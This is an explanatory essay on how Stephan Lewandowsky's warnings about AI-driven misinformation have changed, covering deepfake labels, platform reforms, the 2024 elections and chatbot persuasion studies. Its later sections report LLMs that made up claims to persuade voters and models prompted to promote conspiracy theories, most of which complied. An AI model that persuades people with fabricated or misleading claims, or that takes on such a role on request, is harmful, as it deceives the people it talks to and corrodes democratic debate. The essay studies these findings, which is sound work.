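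The warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it. Spearing and colleagues had expected it to work better if the witness seemed less credible. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. Participants believed the Indian-accented version more, perhaps because they could hear the flaws in an artificial British voice more easily. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. On average, discrediting her lowered guilt ratings more than the warning did, but it did not make the warning more effective. Together, the warning and the discrediting removed only about half of the video's effect.

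Some of the remaining influence may be reasonable. The warning said that the content was "likely to be false", so it might have been true, and there was no other suspect in the briefing. Spearing and colleagues think the lack of an alternative may matter, just as readers of the warehouse story keep citing the gas cylinders until they hear of another cause. They also describe an encouraging exception from an earlier study of a misleading AI-written article. A warning that AI makes errors had no effect by itself, but combined with a later correction it eliminated the article's influence.

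Researchers outside Lewandowsky's group have reached mixed conclusions about deepfakes. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in two countries in which viewers found altered videos of politicians far less believable than genuine footage, but the videos still hurt the politicians' reputations. This supports Clark and Lewandowsky's main point, and the study did not rely on invented characters as theirs did. But WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports work involving the political scientist Christopher Lucas that found nothing special about the format. Gillian Murphy, who led a study of false memories, also saw no "uniquely powerful threat" in deepfakes compared with older kinds of misinformation, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. She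 conceded that they might do more harm if they went viral.

Lucas and Murphy asked whether deepfakes mislead people more than other fakes do, so their findings don't show that labels work. But the findings weaken the case for a ban specifically on deepfakes. Few people would want to ban every false article. If deepfakes mislead people about as much as false articles do, and labels only partly correct both, to a similar degree, then deepfakes pose the same problem that Lewandowsky has studied in written misinformation since 2005.

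### From training people to changing platforms

One alternative to labelling each message is boosting, which means training or informing people so they can spot manipulation themselves. Carrella and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who first learned about their own personality became better at recognizing ads aimed at it. The experiment did not measure whether the ads became less persuasive, and the pop-up results are a reason to doubt that recognition is enough. The team wants to try boosting and pop-ups together.

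Lewandowsky's fullest account of what to do is *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a report that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in April 2026. He was a joint lead author among twelve authors, and the report does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Lewandowsky and his co-authors recommend boosts such as teaching "lateral reading", which means leaving a web page to see what other sources say about it. They cite a very large study of nine ways to help people resist misinformation, in which almost all worked and short media literacy tips did especially well. But they call the effects of such training modest and consider it a misdiagnosis to blame individuals for being misinformed.

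In their view the cause lies in the "attention economy". Platforms earn money from ads, so they rank posts by how well they hold people's attention, and negative, emotional and hostile material holds it best. The report therefore proposes several ways to change what platforms show and how they earn their money:

- Platforms would stop paying accounts that spread misinformation and show their posts to fewer people.
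- Everyone who had engaged with a false post would receive the correction.
- A tax on digital advertising, with higher rates for larger firms, would push platforms towards subscriptions.
- Users could choose another company's algorithm to sort their feed, and that company could use the data the platform already holds on them.
- People could stake money on the accuracy of a post, and lose it if a jury of other users found the post false.

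The evidence is better for changing what people see than for changing how platforms earn money. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a search-engine experiment in ten countries in which ranking unreliable sites lower cut engagement with misinformation by more than half. In another experiment, on X, participants grew less hostile towards the other party when researchers moved antidemocratic posts down their feeds. Lower ranking could also keep people from seeing a deepfake such as the fake confession, while a label relies on them to discount it after they have seen it. The staking scheme has only been tested in small experiments, and the case for the advertising tax is mostly an argument about incentives.

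Letting users choose their own algorithm may disappoint, because many might pick one that favors views they already hold. The report itself cites an analysis of 208 million Facebook users that attributed about a third of the separation between political camps to the algorithm and two-thirds to people's own preference for material they agreed with.

Scharfbillig and colleagues defend acting on incomplete evidence with a principle they call "Minimum Viable Evidence". Because technology changes faster than science can follow, they argue, researchers and governments should begin testing remedies before they have fully proved the harm, and adjust the remedies as results come in. This works well for a change in ranking that a platform can reverse within a day. It is harder to apply to a new tax or to the report's largest proposal, digital sovereignty, which would make Europeans less dependent on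 platforms and infrastructure controlled from abroad. To achieve this, the report recommends European cloud services and public and private funding for decentralized networks such as Mastodon, which no single company or government controls. It also recommends that government offices post on these networks.

### What the report recommends on AI

Scharfbillig and colleagues find only limited evidence that generative AI has transformed recent elections. They cite a count of 215 incidents across the 50 democracies that held national elections in 2024, with at least one in 80 percent of those countries, but the count treats any political use of generative AI as an incident, even a harmless one. In a footnote, they describe the impact of microtargeted political ads as "limited but replicable".

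They worry more about what they call "epistemia", the feeling of knowing something because a chatbot has explained it fluently. An LLM produces likely sequences of words whether or not they are true, and they fear that people will absorb its answers without noticing when nothing supports them. They go too far in saying that LLMs never admit to not knowing something, since current models sometimes do. They also see benefits. In experiments, conversations with LLMs have persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories, and LLMs could summarize thousands of citizens' comments for a public consultation.

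Their main recommendation on AI is that Europe should support its own models, built with transparent and ethically sourced data and tested for their effects on society. One candidate is EuroLLM-22B, an open model released in December 2025 that covers all 24 official EU languages. European ownership would reduce the risk that a foreign company or government slants the answers, which they illustrate with reports that X's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. But it would do nothing about epistemia, because a European LLM also works by predicting words. Scharfbillig and colleagues similarly warn that digital sovereignty as a whole could leave Europe with its own version of the same problems if its new platforms also make money by selling attention.

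## How have his warnings changed since ChatGPT appeared?

In February 2024, Lewandowsky and two co-authors warned about political ads that AI had tailored to voters' personalities. By the end of 2025 he had not withdrawn that warning, but he was also worried about who builds chatbots and who misuses them, and he told an interviewer that the same technology could help correct misinformation. He made two of the statements in the table alone, in an interview with Economic.bg and in a comment for Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, and the rest with co-authors.

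| Date | Who | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues | The internet lets senders fit messages to psychological profiles |
| November 2023 | Lewandowsky and Cook | Disinformation harms democracy; no mention of AI |
| January 2024 | Lewandowsky, van der Linden and Norman | The same theme; no mention of AI |
| February 2024 | Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky | AI puts "large-scale furtive manipulation" within reach |
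| 2025 | Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues | Microtargeting works, and "transparency may not be enough" |
| Late 2025 | Lewandowsky | LLMs both spread and correct misinformation |
| December 2025 | Lewandowsky | Somebody could build or prompt an LLM to work against democracy |
| April 2026 | Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues | Little evidence so far that AI has transformed elections; people may trust fluent answers too much |

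This record has gaps. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so he had only a month of that year to react to it. A short search found no public remarks by him on generative AI from 2023, no German-language interviews about it, and only joint research from the second half of 2026, but it could easily have missed a talk or a radio interview. The Bristol experiments used the early-2023 version of ChatGPT, so he was probably working on the subject well before he wrote about it for the public.

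AI did not become the main focus of Lewandowsky's research after the op-ed. Eight days later, the University of Potsdam's *Future Prospects* (2024) introduced a project on how social media influence democracy, which he had just launched with philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and others.

### The forecasts for 2024 and their critics

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected AI to disrupt those elections. Some researchers had doubted this before the op-ed appeared. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Misinformation was already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very little of it, and a small group of very active users consumed most of it. Additional misinformation would compete for the same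 limited attention. They also pointed out that AI makes a tailored message cheaper to write but no cheaper to deliver.

They also calculated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance between them. That is a very high bar, because a single false claim about a stolen election could do serious harm even if most of what people read remained accurate. The three authors also accepted that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere.

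After the elections, two of them returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) and concluded that the large effects people had predicted for 2024 did not happen. One reason is that voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal impact.

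Another reason is that people judge a message by its source. A grainy phone video shared by the BBC will influence people more than a polished one from a stranger, and AI can do little to make the stranger more trustworthy. Campaigns also used AI less than they could have. According to a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, most campaign teams in 2024 used it for tasks such as drafting emails and organizing events, and many staff didn't know how to do more.

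*Don't Panic (Yet)* also criticizes the Bristol experiments for relying on ratings of persuasiveness, which it says produce much larger effects than measured changes in attitude. The criticism is fair, but the Bristol team had already called its effects small.

Some of these reasons will last longer than others. Attention will stay scarce, but campaign staff can learn to use AI. The field experiments tested ads and ordinary campaigning, not conversations with a chatbot. Nobody can rerun the 2024 elections without AI, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The lack of a visible effect weakens the case for urgency, but it doesn't refute the op-ed's title, which said only that tailored ads "could" transform elections.

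Simon and Altay are closer to Lewandowsky on the main threat to elections than the title of their paper suggests. They think politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI, and he has made a similar argument about Donald Trump for years. They disagree with him more about how readily people believe what they are told. Lewandowsky told Economic.bg that people have evolved to believe others by default. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were good at spotting false news and tended to be too skeptical of true news. Both could be right, because people are already on guard when a researcher asks them to judge headlines, whereas the default Lewandowsky describes applies when they have no particular reason to be suspicious.

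Lewandowsky did not mention either paper in his interview or in his comment for Scientific American. He and Altay later co-wrote *Fractured Reality* with ten others, and its cautious view of AI in elections is close to what Altay had already argued. But the report isn't Lewandowsky's own reply to the papers, and readers can't tell from it which of the twelve changed their minds.

### Two chatbot studies and his two questions

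In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published studies suggesting that chatbots could persuade voters, which ads mostly fail to do. In the *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that the conversation moved people "a couple of percentage points" towards the chatbot's candidate. He called this "not a huge effect" but substantially more than he would expect from a campaign video. Many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

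The effects were larger among about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. Voters probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, which would make them easier for a chatbot to persuade on the ballot measure.

The British study with nearly 77,000 participants, published in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, found only a small benefit from personalization or from using a larger model. Training and instructing the model to present evidence helped most. The more factual claims the model made, the more persuasive it was, even when some of the claims were wrong. Rand explained that a model which runs out of accurate evidence starts "making up claims". In the *Nature* study, the models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the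 others, especially the pro-Trump model.

These experiments had people discuss politics with a chatbot. Simon and Altay had already noted that participants in earlier studies of this kind were paid and might not engage in the same way at home. Voters have to choose to spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot, whereas they see ads without asking for them.

Lewandowsky, who had no part in either study, responded by asking how people could guard against, or at least detect, LLMs designed around an ideology "antithetical to democracy". He also asked how to stop anyone from using prompts to turn existing models into "antidemocratic persuasive agents". This second question extends the concern from the companies and governments that build models to anyone who can type instructions into one.

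Neither question mentions personality or targeted ads, which had been the whole subject of the op-ed. But he was commenting on other people's research, which had found that personalization added little, so he may just have been responding to those results.

Lewandowsky's first question, how anyone would detect subtle attempts to steer a chatbot, is also a problem for the skeptics. Simon and Altay concede that they can't rule out a company steering its own chatbot for political ends. They expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts, leading to a public backlash and legal action.

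### "Both"

When Economic.bg asked Lewandowsky whether models like ChatGPT amplify disinformation or can also be part of the solution, he answered "both." He said they were "very successful" at changing people's minds about conspiracy theories in conversation, but could also generate misinformation, including "personally tailored messages that exploit people’s personal vulnerabilities." The interviewer had already suggested that the models could help, so his answer is only weak evidence that he had become more hopeful.

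The headline, "The battle with AI generated content is about to be lost", makes him sound more pessimistic than he was. When asked about people who struggle to tell AI text from human text, Lewandowsky said he suspected that this battle "has been lost or is about to be lost", because there would soon be no difference left to detect. He did not say that the fight against false content was lost. A reader can check a claim without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Simon, Altay and Mercier had already accepted in 2023 that people could mistake AI output for human work, and this did not change their conclusion.

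In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of his answer in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an LLM that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

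| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – |

Lewandowsky was right that LLMs can both help and harm, but he attributed the benefit to conversation and the harm to tailored messages. In these experiments, conversations with GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. Participants thought GPT-4o's arguments were stronger when it was promoting a theory. This also counts against Simon and Altay's cautious hope that LLMs might be more persuasive when the evidence is on their side.

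The results for GPT-5.2 partly answer his question about prompts. When the researchers asked it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most cases, and belief in the theory fell. So a company can build a model that resists this kind of misuse, although the other three models mostly complied. A simple instruction to be accurate also reduced GPT-4o's power to mislead by about two-thirds. The rest is harder to remove, because a model can mislead with true facts if it leaves out the context. These safeguards don't address his other question, because a company that wanted its model to mislead people would leave them out. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

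The experiments also give some grounds for optimism. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16 percent of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent in the group that heard the case for the theory. People may also be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. In the last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would publicly post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points, while Claude, the most effective promoter, raised it by only about 9.

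Corrections worked better than Lewandowsky's own research would suggest. In a second conversation, people learned that the unrestricted GPT-4o had misled them and received a rebuttal of each false claim. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. One possible explanation is the detail of the rebuttals. Another is that Costello and colleagues asked people directly what they believed, whereas studies of the continued influence effect use indirect questions, which can detect an influence that people don't report.

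A propagandist would not follow up with a correction, so somebody else would have to supply it quickly. AI may help with that too. Savat (2026) reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that, according to research from Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology, AI could help counter election misinformation as fast as it spreads.

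AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity Full Fact checked, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October. This evidence from outside the laboratory supports Lewandowsky's concern about volume, although Full Fact chooses what to check, so its caseload is not a fair sample of what people see.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assesses the harm that 112 pieces of false AI content could cause. People in Britain saw this content tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 pieces created a substantively false or misleading impression, but only 46 had real potential to cause a specific harm, such as financial loss, unrest or damage to health. The other 66 had very limited potential or none. These are judgments about what could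 happen, and the researchers describe the collection as a snapshot. Effects on political attitudes are one of eight kinds of harm they considered, so the figures are weak evidence about elections in particular.

### What changed and what did not

The clearest change is that his warnings cover more threats. The op-ed was about campaigns that exploit a voter's personality. By late 2025 Lewandowsky was also asking about the people who design and prompt the models, and a few months later *Fractured Reality* warned about readers who trust a chatbot's fluent answers too readily. His work with Simon Clark added deepfakes, which the two say somebody could use to influence an election by discrediting an opponent.

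Lewandowsky has warned about tailored messages throughout, but his claims about them have become less consistent. He and his co-authors called the benefits of microtargeting "well-established" in 2025 and "limited but replicable" in 2026. The second description fits the evidence better, but he wrote it with eleven other authors, and in the interview he had repeated the warning without saying how large the effect was. He has not said publicly that the studies of 2024 and 2025 changed his view of the effect.

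He links one change to evidence from the pop-up experiments, which made him and his colleagues doubt that transparency would be enough. In the interview he also doubted that teaching critical thinking would solve the problem, though he called it "a nice concept" and said schools should teach it. He wanted public control over the platforms' algorithms instead. He said the platforms know how to make false information less visible, as Facebook showed before the 2020 US election, but that the political will to do so is missing.

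His influence on European digital law through the 2020 EU report suggests that this preference for changing the system predates ChatGPT. The failure of the pop-ups may have strengthened his view, but it can't have been the origin. When Economic.bg asked whether Europe was doing enough about disinformation, he said that "a dozen plutocrats in Silicon Valley" should no longer shape what 450 million Europeans read, and he did not bring up AI.
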